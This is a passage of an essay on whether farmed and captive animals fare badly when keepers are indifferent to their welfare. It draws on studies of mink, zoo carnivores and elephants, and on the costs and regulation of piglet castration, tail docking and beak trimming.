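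However, a farmer doesn't change a hen's conditions at random. He gives her more food and protects her from predators, which improves her life, but he also gives her less space, which worsens it. St Jules offers the argument as a weak presumption for cases where we know nothing else, and is reluctant to apply it where we know more. We know a lot about barns, so it is better to ask how each change affects the hen.

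Another commenter pointed out that St Jules treats evolutionary fitness and welfare as if they went together. In a place with plenty of food and many predators, the animals that breed best might be those that are always terrified. St Jules accepts the point but still expects fitness and welfare to go together more often than not. The problem is worse on a farm, where breeders choose which hens reproduce. Over generations, they could produce a hen that suits her barn, in that she lays many eggs there, but she might still feel awful.

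Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the hen is worse off than she would have been in conditions that suit her. If her welfare would average +5 in those conditions, it might still be +3 in worse ones. St Jules explicitly says that the argument gives reason to expect negative welfare only if welfare was at or below zero to begin with.

He also mentions, on the other side, that animals seek what feels good and avoid what feels bad. If an animal is equally likely to first encounter a reward or an equally strong harm, she will afterwards return to the reward and avoid the harm, which should raise her average welfare. This helps a wild animal, but it helps a caged one only as far as she can choose where to go.

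### Are bad events stronger than good ones?

The fourth and last argument comes from psychology. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on relationships, learning, emotion and memory, and concluded that bad events generally affect people more than equally good ones. People are more upset at losing $50 than pleased at gaining it. In one study that tracked people daily, a bad day lowered their wellbeing the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next.

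Rozin and Royzman found similar patterns in animals. In a 1948 experiment, Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at one end of an alley, and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had received electric shocks. Rats pulled harder in both cases when they were closer to the food or the shock site, but the increase was steeper for the shock. Animals can also learn to avoid a taste after a single bout of nausea, but usually take longer to learn to like one.

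The general claim that bad is stronger than good may not be enough to show that an animal with equal amounts of both in her life must be below zero. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Corns (2018) argues that the claim is too vague to test. Baumeister and colleagues count many different things as "strength", including how long an effect lasts, how well people remember an event and how much it motivates them. They treat slower processing of bad information as a sign of strength in one place and faster processing in another. If both results count in favour of the claim, it is hard to see what would count against it.

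Corns offers other explanations for the findings. An insult from a partner may matter more than a hug because people expect hugs from their partners, not insults. Bad events may carry more information because they are rarer, or have larger effects because more is at stake, as with a serious injury. None of these explanations requires bad events to have larger effects simply because they are bad. They also make it harder to apply the bias to a neglected hen, because if bad events have large effects when they are rare and surprising, they should have smaller effects in a barn where they happen every day.

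Corns's criticism still allows narrower claims, such as that unpleasant states take up more attention than pleasant ones. But an experience's effects on attention, learning and memory are different from how bad it feels. A rat may remember one shock for longer than a hundred meals even if the shock caused less suffering than the meals gave pleasure.

If a bad event feels three times as strong as a comparable good one, the hen needs more than three good events for every bad one to stay above zero. That makes her more likely to fall below it, but we still don't know how many good events she has. Baumeister and colleagues say that many good events can outweigh a single bad one, and Rozin and Royzman accept that good events are much more common than bad ones. Their evidence for this comes mostly from people, few of whom live in conditions like the hen's.

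### How the ordinary day feels

This leaves out the uneventful hours, which may matter most. Browning and Veit argue that the average day usually affects an animal's lifetime welfare more than even a very painful death does, because deaths are short. They discuss an example from the philosopher Horta, who criticizes the idea that nature is idyllic.

A pair of cod produces two million eggs, of which only two become adults. Suppose that a tenth hatch, that each young fish has a tenth of an adult's sentience, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. The total is equivalent to about 2.3 days of adult suffering. The two survivors live for 16 years each. If the dying fish suffer as intensely as possible, at 100 on a scale of 100, and the survivors' lives are only barely good, at 0.1, the survivors' pleasure still outweighs the suffering by about five to one. (Browning and Veit say more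 than eight to one, which doesn't follow from their figures.)

The example shows that even a very small average can matter a lot when it applies for 16 years. If the survivors' average were −0.1 instead of +0.1, their long lives would add to the suffering instead of outweighing it.

There is some reason to think the number is positive. Rozin and Royzman report work by Cacioppo and colleagues on a "positivity offset": people tend to treat fairly neutral things as slightly good, and when good and bad influences are both very weak, the net result is slightly positive. This fits the idea that people's resting mood is mildly pleasant, though it is evidence about how people evaluate things, not a direct measure of mood. Browning and Veit suggest that the same may be true of animals, since an animal that enjoys being alive is more likely to try to stay alive. They add that exploring is probably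 enjoyable in itself. A hen in a bare cage has very little to explore, so she may not get much of that enjoyment.

A mildly positive baseline makes it harder to argue that neglected animals fall below zero by default. Taking away a hen's pleasures need not make her miserable. Something has to lower her welfare below zero and keep it there long enough to matter.

Of the four arguments, the one about persistent needs gives the best reason to think that evolved animals fall below the neutral point by default, because an unmet need can last for most of a day or most of a life. The mismatch argument also concerns average welfare, but it implies only a decline, which may stop above the neutral point. The negativity bias concerns the effects of single events, as does the smoke detector principle, unless false alarms come so often that the hen hardly calms down between them.

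The higher a hen's baseline welfare, the longer or more strongly she would have to feel an unmet need for her day to fall below zero. If she is awake for 16 hours at a baseline of +1 per hour, a need that lowers her welfare by 2 points per hour for eight of those hours brings her day's total to zero. If the need lasts all 16 hours, the total is −16. A keeper who protects her from hunger and foxes could still leave her at −16 if what she lacks matters that much to her and lacking it doesn't stop her laying.

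## Confinement and blocked motivation

A hen on a wire floor will sometimes make dustbathing movements even though there is no dust. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of a behaviour motivated mainly from within the animal. A farmer can end an animal's hunger by feeding it. But animals are also motivated to perform some behaviours for their own sake, and supplying the result doesn't end that motivation.

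A plausible reason is that wild animals had to work to get the result. A wild bird had to build her own nest, so a drive that ended when she finished building worked as well as one that ended when she had a nest. The difference matters only when a keeper provides the nest, because the drive to build would then continue.

Nielsen and colleagues separate needs from wants. A behaviour is a need if the animal's welfare suffers when she can't perform it, and a want if she would choose it but shows no measurable harm without it. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what happens when they prevent the behaviour.

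### What mink will pay to swim

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) studied the welfare of fur-farmed mink. On a fur farm, a mink lives in a wire cage about 90 cm long, 40 cm wide and 30 cm high, with a nest box, drinking water and paste-like food. Wild mink patrol territories 1 to 4 km long and often hunt in water.

The researchers gave each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary cage connected to seven compartments. One had a pool of water 20 cm deep, another had a second nest, and the others had a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, unfamiliar objects that changed daily, or nothing. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a door. The researchers loaded the doors with up to 1.25 kg and changed the weight each week. If mink keep visiting a compartment as its door gets heavier, they value it highly.

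The mink valued the pool most by all four of the researchers' measures. They spent the most effort on reaching it, pushed heavier doors for it than for anything else, and cut their visits least as the doors got heavier.

So far this shows only a preference, and Shevlin's warning about preferences applies. The researchers therefore shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool. It didn't rise when they lost the empty compartment or the second nest, which they had valued moderately. In Nielsen and colleagues' terms, the second nest looks like a want and the pool like a need.

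Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough call the response to losing the pool indistinguishable from the response to losing food, which is probably too strong. Their manuscript gives a test statistic of 2.47 for the difference, which would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so either the figure is a misprint or hunger was worse. Some of the rise in cortisol without the pool may also reflect exertion, since cortisol helps to fuel activity and the mink whose cortisol rose most were those that became most active.

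A fur farmer could also object that mink on farms have never had a pool, and may not miss what they have never known. The experiment couldn't test this, because every mink in it had used a pool for weeks before losing it.

### Boredom in a barren cage

In a later experiment, *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) compared mink that had grown up with and without extra things to do. They wanted to know whether animals in barren cages are bored, apathetic or depressed, since people had used all three words for the same inactive animals. They reasoned that bored animals should take more interest in everything, even unpleasant things. Apathetic animals should take less interest in everything, and animals that had lost the capacity for pleasure should take less interest in rewards.

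The researchers tested 29 mink, about ten months old. For the previous seven months, 13 of them could enter a second cage with running water, shelves and objects such as dog toys, and got new objects every month. The other 16 had only a plain wire cage, though it was larger than most farm cages. The researchers then presented the mink with ten things, including a moving toothbrush (which mink love to chase), a scented candle, a puff of air and a handling glove.

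The mink in plain cages approached everything sooner than the mink with the second cage did, even things that frightened mink. They also spent longer investigating, most clearly with neutral objects such as the candle. They showed as many signs of fear as the others, so they weren't simply bolder. Three mink slept through most of at least one test, and all three had the second cage.

This fits boredom rather than apathy or depression. It also partly answers the farmer, because the mink in plain cages had lived without the extra water and toys since they were about three months old and still behaved as if they lacked something. Meagher and Mason add that earlier work found more physiological stress in mink kept this way. They can't be certain that a bored mink feels the way a bored person does, but people who live in monotony, such as prisoners serving life sentences, find it unpleasant.

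Nor does the experiment show how unpleasant a mink's boredom is. It may be mild, though a barren cage is barren all day.

### Why some carnivores pace

Many carnivores in zoos pace, walking the same short route over and over. In 2003 the biologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason found that species with large natural ranges paced more and lost more of their infants. Range size predicted these problems better than frustrated hunting, which people had long assumed was the cause of the pacing. The study drew on more than 1,000 scientific articles about 35 species, the Associated Press (2003) reported. Polar bears did worst. In the wild they range over about 31,000 square miles, and a typical zoo gave them about a millionth of that. In zoos they spent 25 per cent of their time pacing, and 65 per cent of their infants died.

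*The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor, Mason and colleagues, 2023) used newer data to test whether these animals need space, as the earlier findings seem to show. Range size still predicted pacing, but it explained only 18 per cent of the differences between species, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young.

A better predictor was how itinerant a species is, meaning how far it moves between parts of its range over the year. Bandeli and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance an animal travels in a day by the perimeter of its yearly range. A circular range of 100 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 35 km, so an animal that walks 3.5 km a day scores 0.1. Itinerant species score low because they use a small part of their range at a time and then move on. Wolves score 0.08 and coyotes 0.86.

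This ratio explained 63 per cent of the differences in pacing, or 44 per cent without polar bears, which are an extreme case. Species with low ratios also lost more of their young. Once the researchers accounted for the ratio and left out polar bears, range size had no further predictive value. The distance a species walks each day didn't predict pacing either, so lack of exercise doesn't seem to be why these animals pace.

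An itinerant animal regularly has to decide when to leave, where to go and where to settle, and it often meets unfamiliar places. Bandeli and colleagues infer that such animals need choices, novelty and problems to solve more than they need extra space. They acknowledge that a comparison between species can't identify exactly what frustrates a captive animal. Space may still matter within a species. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* reports that tigers in smaller enclosures tend to pace more. But larger enclosures may also contain more to do.

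Mink score 0.36, which makes them fairly settled. Bandeli and colleagues think this helps explain why they breed even on intensive farms. But mink also pushed heavy doors to reach a pool, so a species can cope with captivity much better than polar bears do and still have needs that its cage doesn't meet.

### What pacing shows about suffering

Pacing is a stereotypy, a movement that an animal repeats many times with no obvious purpose. In *Can't stop, won't stop* (2004), Mason and Latham estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform stereotypies. They also reviewed studies that measured welfare in other ways. About 68 per cent of the situations that cause or increase stereotypies also reduce welfare. But among animals living in the same poor conditions, about 60 per cent of accounts link stereotypies with better welfare, and about 20 per cent with worse.

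If many mink pace on one farm and few do on another, the first farm is probably worse for mink. Within that farm, however, the mink that pace may be better off than the ones that lie still. Lund and Jeppesen note in *The relationship between stress, stereotypic behavior and physiological state in farmed mink* that animals with many stereotypies tend to have lower cortisol than those with few.

Mason and Latham suggest several explanations. Pacing may give an animal some of what the cage lacks, or the repetition may be calming. Either would relieve distress, so animals that pace would feel better than those that don't. Pacing can also become a habit that continues after conditions improve, or result from brain changes that make an animal repeat all kinds of behaviour. A polar bear that still paces in an excellent new enclosure might therefore still be suffering because of the old one, or might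 no longer be suffering.

Mason's *Stereotypies and Suffering* (1991) concludes that an animal that develops a stereotypy has probably had poor welfare, but that the amount of stereotypy doesn't measure how poor. It is riskier to infer from a lack of stereotypy that an animal's welfare is good. In Meagher and Mason's experiment, the mink that paced most tended to be less interested in new things, while those that lay awake without moving tended to be more interested. These links were weak and need replication. If they hold, a mink that looks calm may be among the most bored.

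### Control

A caged animal often can't do anything about what bothers her. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes experiments from 1967 in which the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested how this lack of control affects dogs. One group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, which ended only when the partner pressed. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to jump, but dogs without that control failed to learn.

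Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and called this learned helplessness. In 2016 they reversed the theory. Experiments on rats had shown that prolonged shocks strongly activate certain serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes rats passive and more fearful. If a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, part of the prefrontal cortex detects that it has control and weakens the response. When researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn the wheel but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated it in rats without control, they later escaped normally.

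On this account, animals respond passively to prolonged bad events by default, and must learn that they have control. A keeper can therefore leave an animal helpless just by never giving her a chance to influence what happens to her. The benefit of control can also last. Rats that controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected against the effects of uncontrollable shocks 56 days later.

But there are good reasons not to apply these results directly to hens. The effects of uncontrollable shocks wear off in two or three days, although a hen is caged for much longer than a session of shocks lasts. Stress hormones rise as much in rats that have control as in those that don't, so control doesn't seem to make the shocks themselves less unpleasant. Most of the experiments used males, and control didn't protect female rats, which turned the wheel just as well but relied on brain circuits for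 habit. Because the passivity follows shocks, these experiments show only that a lack of control can make other troubles worse, not that an animal suffers from it when nothing else is bothering her.

### Long lives in captivity

Confinement usually doesn't shorten animals' lives, though we might expect it to if it were so bad for them. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84 per cent lived longer in zoos, including all the carnivores. Fast-breeding species that die young in the wild gained the most, since zoos protect them from predators and disease. The figures count only animals that reached their first birthday, so they exclude infant deaths, which are a problem in some zoo carnivores.

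Elephants are an exception. Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, studied females in European zoos and compared them with elephants in protected populations elsewhere:

| | Median lifespan in zoos | Median lifespan in comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years | 56.0 years in Amboseli National Park, Kenya |
| Asian elephants | 18.9 years | 41.7 years in the Burmese logging industry |

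The zoo figures are for elephants born in captivity, and the Amboseli figure leaves out deaths that people caused. Including those deaths lowers the Amboseli figure to 35.9 years, still more than twice the zoo figure. Adult African elephants in zoos were surviving better by 2005, but their risk of dying was still 2.8 times that of the Amboseli elephants.

Tidière and colleagues note that long-lived animals face few dangers in the wild, so zoos have little to protect them from. That explains why elephants gain little from zoos, but not why they die decades earlier there. Captivity alone doesn't explain it either, because the logging elephants were captive too. Clubb and colleagues suspect stress, obesity or both. If obesity is the main cause, the zoo elephants' lives aren't necessarily unhappy, even though they are shorter.

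Polar bears are the clearest example of how an animal can live long and still have poor welfare. They are among the worst pacers in zoos, yet *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* reports that they have consistently survived better there than in the wild. A zoo can lengthen a bear's life with food, safety and medicine, but these don't give it anything to do, and it can be bored every day of a long life. As with the adult cod, whether extra years make things better or worse for the bear depends on whether its average day is good or bad, and we can't tell that from its age at death.

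A long life isn't a reliable sign of a healthy body. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that male king penguins live to a median of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. Yet chemical marks on their DNA suggest that zoo penguins are biologically 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild penguins of the same age. The researchers attribute both differences to a sheltered life with plenty of food and little exercise.

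### Has domestication removed these needs?

Nielsen and colleagues reviewed the evidence on domestication and found that it mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour, not whether the animal is motivated to perform it. Domestic pigs and chickens are less active and less watchful than their wild relatives, and tolerate strangers better. But sows still try to build nests, and hens still want to perch and dustbathe. In one experiment, researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people. The birds became calmer and explored less, but their motivation to perch and dustbathe didn't change. The mink that pushed heavy doors to reach a pool came from a line bred in captivity for more than 70 generations.

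Domestication does more to reduce fear. Over ten generations, researchers bred a line of mink that were less afraid of people and unfamiliar things. A study of 26,371 farm mink found that curiosity and fearfulness are partly heritable and don't affect litter size or pelt quality. A farmer could breed calmer mink without losing output, but Nielsen and colleagues note that farmers may not do so. A farmer indifferent to the animals' welfare would do it only if calmer mink saved him trouble.

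### What an indifferent keeper leaves out

Confinement distresses an animal when it blocks something she is driven to do even if she already has what it would get her, and the drive doesn't fade. The distress should be greater if she has nothing else to do and can't get away from what bothers her. A settled animal might be content in a cage that lets her do what she is most driven to do.

An indifferent keeper has little reason to provide such a cage. He feeds a mink because she must eat to grow a pelt, but she can grow one without swimming. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, a study of simpler additions to mink cages, describes water baths and other elaborate additions as unfeasible on commercial farms because they are too expensive to build or maintain, or need frequent replacement.

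Floor space is expensive in any barn. Variety is a recurring expense because objects stop being new, and mink researchers had to replace or add to them every day or every month. Giving an animal control requires spare capacity, because it can choose between two dens only if one is empty, and a keeper who is cutting costs will see an empty den as waste. The animal may also choose something that loses the keeper money. A hen that decides where to lay, for example, might lay where the egg is hard to collect.

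Some welfare improvements also benefit the farmer. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* found that simple objects improved the breeding success of farmed mink as well as their welfare, so a farmer indifferent to welfare would buy them if the extra young covered the cost. Pigs in barren pens can start biting each other's tails, which gives farmers some reason to provide material to chew. Rules can help where these incentives are too weak. According to *Early-life enrichment in American mink*, guidelines in Canada and the United States require one movable object in each mink's pen, and such objects reduce stereotypies and boredom.

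A ball doesn't give a caged mink more room to move, though. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that farmers cannot prevent or substantially reduce the harm from restricted movement while they keep mink in the present cages. The mink would need different housing, which an indifferent farmer won't pay for while his mink keep growing and breeding.

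## Pain that costs the keeper nothing

Cheap improvements are a better test of indifference than expensive ones. An indifferent farmer won't build his mink a pool, but a farmer who cared about them might not either, because pools are expensive. If a procedure hurts an animal and a few cents' worth of painkiller would prevent much of the pain, a farmer who gives the animal's welfare even a little weight will buy it. An indifferent farmer will buy it only if it pays for itself.

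Castrating piglets, docking (shortening) their tails and trimming hens' beaks all come close to this description. Farmers do these things for commercial reasons, and the pain is no part of the purpose. A farmer who castrates a piglet for the sake of the meat causes pain without any further effort, and relieving it would take extra work. This is a difficulty for the rival view that misery takes effort to produce.

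### Castration

Meat from uncastrated male pigs can have an unpleasant smell and taste, called boar taint. Castration prevents this and makes the pigs less aggressive. EU law allows farmers to castrate piglets without pain relief in the first seven days of life. *Analgesia and/or anaesthesia during piglet castration* (Scollo, Galli and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure on an Italian farm. A worker holds the piglet head down between the legs, makes a one-centimetre cut over each testicle, pulls the testicle out and severs the cord.

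Hansson, Lundeheim and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of local anaesthesia and/or analgesia on pain responses*, tested whether drugs reduce the pain of castration in piglets. In each of 141 litters, they gave one male piglet a local anaesthetic before castration, one a painkiller afterwards, one both and one neither. According to a summary on 3tres3, a pig-farming website, the anaesthetic reduced pain during the operation and the painkiller reduced it afterwards. All four piglets were handled and cut, so the stress of handling can't explain the differences between them.

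The pain of castration outlasts the operation. *Behavior of Piglets in an Observation Arena before and after Surgical Castration* reports that, among 178 piglets, those castrated without anaesthetic showed the most signs of pain, such as changes in how they held their tails. Several groups still behaved differently the next day, including some whose anaesthetic had worn off. Other studies report changes lasting several days. In *Assessing the Effect of Pain Mitigation on Acute Physiological and Behavioral Indicators*, Prybylski, Cagle and colleagues (2026) castrated 93 newborn calves with tight rubber bands. The calves without pain relief were about 30 per cent more restless over the following days than those with it.

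A pig lives for about six months, so a few bad days don't make its whole life bad. Castration without pain relief is evidence of avoidable suffering, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "badly".

### What relief costs

Scollo and colleagues calculated the cost of castrating each of 356 male piglets, with and without drugs. Some piglets received a painkiller and a sedative, and others a painkiller and a local anaesthetic.

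| Cost per male piglet | No relief | Painkiller and sedative | Painkiller and local anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labour | €0.32 | €0.34 | €0.33 |
| Vet | – | €0.51 | €0.54 |
| Drugs | – | €0.26 | €0.31 |
| Extra piglet deaths | – | €2.02 | €2.11 |
| Total (rounded separately) | €0.32 | €3.14 | €3.30 |

Pain relief made castrating piglets about ten times as expensive and added 46 seconds of work per piglet. The drugs account for less than a tenth of the total cost, while the value of piglets that died accounts for nearly two thirds. At least one piglet died in 89 per cent of the litters that received drugs, compared with 60 per cent of those that didn't. No piglet died from the surgery itself. The sow crushed them, or they starved or got too cold. Scollo and colleagues suspect that drowsy or numb piglets couldn't get out of the sow's way.

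If the drugs do kill piglets, a farmer who cares about them also has a reason to hesitate, but the evidence that they do is open to doubt. The researchers assigned each treatment to two whole rooms, so a difference between rooms could look like an effect of the drugs. Hansson and colleagues found no effect on deaths, and *Local Anesthesia in Piglets Undergoing Castration* cites two more trials that found none. Without the deaths, pain relief adds 80 to 90 cents to the cost of a piglet worth €45 at weaning. Without the cost of the vet as well, whom Italian law requires when farmers use anaesthetics, it adds about 30 cents.

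Prices elsewhere vary just as widely. *Pros and Cons of Alternatives to Piglet Castration* puts a painkiller given by the farmer at 30 cents per pig, and gas anaesthesia plus a painkiller given by a vet at €4. The 30-cent painkiller does not relieve the pain of the cut itself.

Pain relief might pay for itself. In *Long-term weight gain and economic impact in pigs castrated under local anaesthesia*, Telles and colleagues (2016) castrated 45 piglets with a local anaesthetic and 45 without. By 102 days of age, the piglets given the anaesthetic had gained more weight, and the researchers judged that the drug could be worth its price. In *Weight gain, behavioral and cortisol changes after orchiectomy*, piglets given the anaesthetic also gained more in the first six days. But Hansson and colleagues found no effect on growth. *Local Anesthesia in Piglets Undergoing Castration* found none either,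 but it followed the piglets for only three weeks, so it can't rule out a later gain.

I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from 90 piglets. But if the gain is real, castration is a poor test of indifference, because a farmer who cared only about money would buy the anaesthetic. Those who don't would be making a mistake or wouldn't know about the gain.

In the last count across Europe, many farmers castrated pigs without pain relief. De Briyne, Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Pig castration*, surveyed veterinary experts in 24 countries in late 2015. The experts' estimates indicated that farmers surgically castrated 61 per cent of male pigs. Of these pigs, 54 per cent had no pain relief, 41 per cent had only a painkiller and 5 per cent had both a painkiller and an anaesthetic. A 2010 estimate put the share without any relief at 79 per cent. The 2015 figures are more than ten years old and come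 from only 40 usable replies, and some countries have since tightened their rules.

### Tail docking

Pigs in crowded or barren pens sometimes bite each other's tails. It often starts with gentle chewing, and once a tail bleeds the biting gets worse. Wounds can become infected, pigs grow more slowly and slaughterhouses reject parts of the carcass. *Phasing out pig tail docking in the EU* (De Briyne, Berg and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that tail biting costs farmers about €2 per pig. Even a farmer who doesn't care about the pigs' welfare therefore has a financial reason to prevent it.

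A pig keeper can reduce tail biting by changing the pen or by docking the pigs' tails. Docking means cutting or burning off part of the tail in the first week of life, usually without pain relief. It causes acute pain and may leave the stump oversensitive for a long time, and it doesn't remove whatever made the pigs bite.

De Briyne and colleagues report research in which undocked pigs with straw and 1.2 square metres each had the same risk of tail biting as docked pigs with no straw and 0.72 square metres each. A farmer with 3.6 square metres can therefore keep either three undocked pigs with straw or five docked pigs without it. A farmer indifferent to their welfare will choose docking.

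EU law has forbidden routine docking since 1994. A farmer may dock only if there is evidence of injuries, and only after trying other measures, such as giving the pigs more space. Most farmers dock anyway. In *Image-based assessment of tail docking and tail biting in slaughtered pigs* (2026), veterinarians examined photographs of 15,000 slaughtered pigs, 5,000 from one slaughterhouse in each of three countries:

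| | Docked | With bite injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 99.4% | 1% |
| Netherlands | 86.5% | about 3.5% |
| Italy | 78.5% | 11.6% |
| All three | 88.1% | 5.4% |

Data from one slaughterhouse can't represent a whole country. In De Briyne and colleagues' 2017 survey, experts estimated that about 95 per cent of pigs were docked in Spain and 92 per cent in the Netherlands, which is close to these figures. Their estimate for Italy was much higher than the figure here, at about 95 per cent. Italy's national programme, which now requires farmers to leave 15 per cent of piglets undocked, may explain the difference. The survey's average across 24 countries was 77 per cent. Most pigs in Britain also have docked tails despite a legal prohibition, as Cant (2026) notes in *Evidence That Routine Tail Docking In Pigs Is Unnecessary*.

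Farmers can cite the second column of the table in defence of docking. The slaughterhouse with the fewest docked pigs had the most bitten ones, and pigs with long tails were 4.6 times as likely to have injuries. That ratio may be too high, because the veterinarians grouped whole tails with nearly full-length tails that had lost their tip, which they thought was probably due to biting. The Italian pigs were also several months older at slaughter than the others, so they had more time to get scars. Still, earlier studies also found that long tails get bitten more, and a farmer who stopped docking and changed nothing else would probably replace the pain of docking with the pain of bites.

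Finland and Sweden ban tail docking, Finland since 2003, and also require more space per pig than EU law does. In one set of interviews, 98 per cent of Swedish pig farmers said they used straw. Experts in the 2017 survey estimated that 1.5 per cent of pigs were docked in Finland and none in Sweden, and De Briyne and colleagues report no large problems with tail biting in either country. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concludes in *Welfare of pigs on farm* that docking works but is unnecessary where housing and management are good.

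Norwegian law made tail docking more trouble. Only a vet may do it, for medical reasons, and the vet must use an anaesthetic and a long-lasting painkiller. De Briyne and colleagues say docking stopped as a result. Docking is a cheap alternative to space and straw partly because the animal's pain costs the keeper nothing.

### Beak trimming

Hens also injure each other by pecking at feathers and skin, so farmers remove the tip of the beak. A hen explores with her beak much as people do with their fingers, and the tip has many nerves.

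In the 1980s the neurobiologist Michael Gentle studied what happens to those nerves. In beaks cut with a hot blade, the severed ends grew into tangled lumps called neuromas, which also form in human amputation stumps and can be painful there. Nerve fibres in the stump fired abnormally when nothing was touching it. This is evidence of nociception, which can occur without felt pain, so the hens' behaviour matters too. Gentle and colleagues found that hens pecked at their surroundings less for weeks after trimming, as a person might avoid using a sore hand.

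Those hens weren't newly hatched when they lost part of their beaks. In a later study, Gentle and colleagues trimmed very young chicks, and the beaks healed without neuromas, though the regrown tips lacked their normal sense organs. Lasting pain seems to depend on when farmers trim and how much they remove. Farmers can avoid some of this pain at little expense by trimming early, but the hen still loses part of her sense of touch.

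The alternatives to beak trimming resemble those for pigs. EFSA's *Welfare of laying hens* recommends preventing harmful pecking so that farmers can phase out trimming. It also recommends housing with loose litter, raised platforms where hens can avoid each other, and a covered veranda to reduce daytime crowding, though a veranda costs more than trimming. Farmers can also choose breeds that peck less.

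### Where the improvements came from

Pain relief for piglet castration has spread mainly through rules. Norway has required both an anaesthetic and a painkiller since 2002, and Sweden since 2016. The Netherlands ended castration without an anaesthetic in 2009 and Switzerland in 2010, and German law now requires one too. Denmark has required a painkiller by law since 2011. Since January 2019, farmers who supply Denmark's main exporting slaughterhouses must also use a local anaesthetic, as Skade, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effect of two methods and two anaesthetics for local anaesthesia of piglets*. That rule is part of a voluntary industry scheme.

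A voluntary Europe-wide agreement has done less. In 2010, representatives of farmers, the meat industry, retailers, scientists, vets and animal welfare groups agreed that all surgical castration would involve pain relief from 2012 and end by 2018. The industry missed both dates.

EU law may change soon, though the plans focus on housing. In its *EU strategy on livestock* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promised a proposal on hens and meat chickens by the end of the year, covering cages, the killing of male chicks and equivalent rules for imports. A proposal on pigs, including a move from crates to pens, is to follow by mid-2027. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft of the first proposal, which the Commission is expected to present on 9 December. Under the draft, existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert.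 The Commission estimates that the measures would add about 0.3 cents to the cost of producing an egg.

The European Commission's promise to end cages followed a petition with 1.4 million signatures. The Commission accepted the petition's demands in 2021, then missed its own 2023 deadline. In November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to set a new timetable. But the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy points out in *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that the court did not order the Commission to ban cages. The Commission could apparently comply by announcing that it no longer intends to act.

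Campaigners, voters and lawmakers wanted these changes because they cared about the animals. The Danish slaughterhouses may have acted only to protect their exports, but that motive depends on customers who care, or on the expectation that they will. As the argument predicts, farmers provide relief that costs more than it earns when someone who values the animals' welfare has some power over the farmers. Change is slow even when the relief costs 30 cents. A keeper whom nobody could pressure would have no reason to provide it.

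### Are farmers indifferent?

Many farmers would object that they care about their animals but can't afford to act on it. The EU's animal welfare commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026) that European citizens, farmers included, "care deeply about animal welfare". When De Briyne and colleagues asked in 2015 what made the promises on castration hard to keep, the most common answer was that consumers don't reimburse farmers for the extra cost.

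A rough calculation supports them. An Irish study found that carcass damage from tail biting cost producers €1.10 per pig, or 43 per cent of their profit margin, which implies a margin of about €2.60. Only males need castrating, so the full extra cost that Scollo and colleagues found averages about €1.45 per pig across both sexes, more than half of that margin. A cost of 30 cents per male averages 15 cents per pig, or about 6 per cent of the margin. These figures combine Irish profits with Italian costs, so they only indicate the scale. A farmer who cares might find 6 per cent bearable, but giving up two pigs in every five to end tail docking could put him out of business if his neighbours don't do the same.

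Competition can therefore produce the same treatment as indifference, even if no farmer is indifferent. Pork buyers mostly can't see how farmers castrate their pigs, so the farms that spend least on pain relief have an advantage. This makes the three procedures weaker evidence about farmers' attitudes, but they are still good evidence about what happens to animals when, for whatever reason, their welfare has almost no weight in the decisions that affect them.

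Competition is only part of the explanation. Laws that allow only vets to give anaesthetics also add to the cost. The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland let farmers give them, and were three of the four countries where more than a fifth of castrated piglets had both an anaesthetic and a painkiller. Respondents in all four countries found using both practical, while those in half of the 24 countries surveyed said that pain relief was not practical and effective, so these doubts seem to come partly from unfamiliarity.

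Farmers may also be wrong about what pays. In *Physiological and economic benefits of abandoning invasive surgical procedures*, researchers replaced surgical castration with a vaccine that has a similar effect, stopped docking tails and clipping teeth, and gave the pigs things to explore. The pigs grew faster, had lower cortisol and were less likely to be injured or die. The researchers' economic model predicts that pork would become cheaper if every American farm did this. They changed everything at once, so we can't tell which change helped, and a forecast for a whole country is much less certain than a trial on pigs. But if they are right, a farmer who knew his business would already have stopped these procedures, even if he didn't care about the pigs' welfare.

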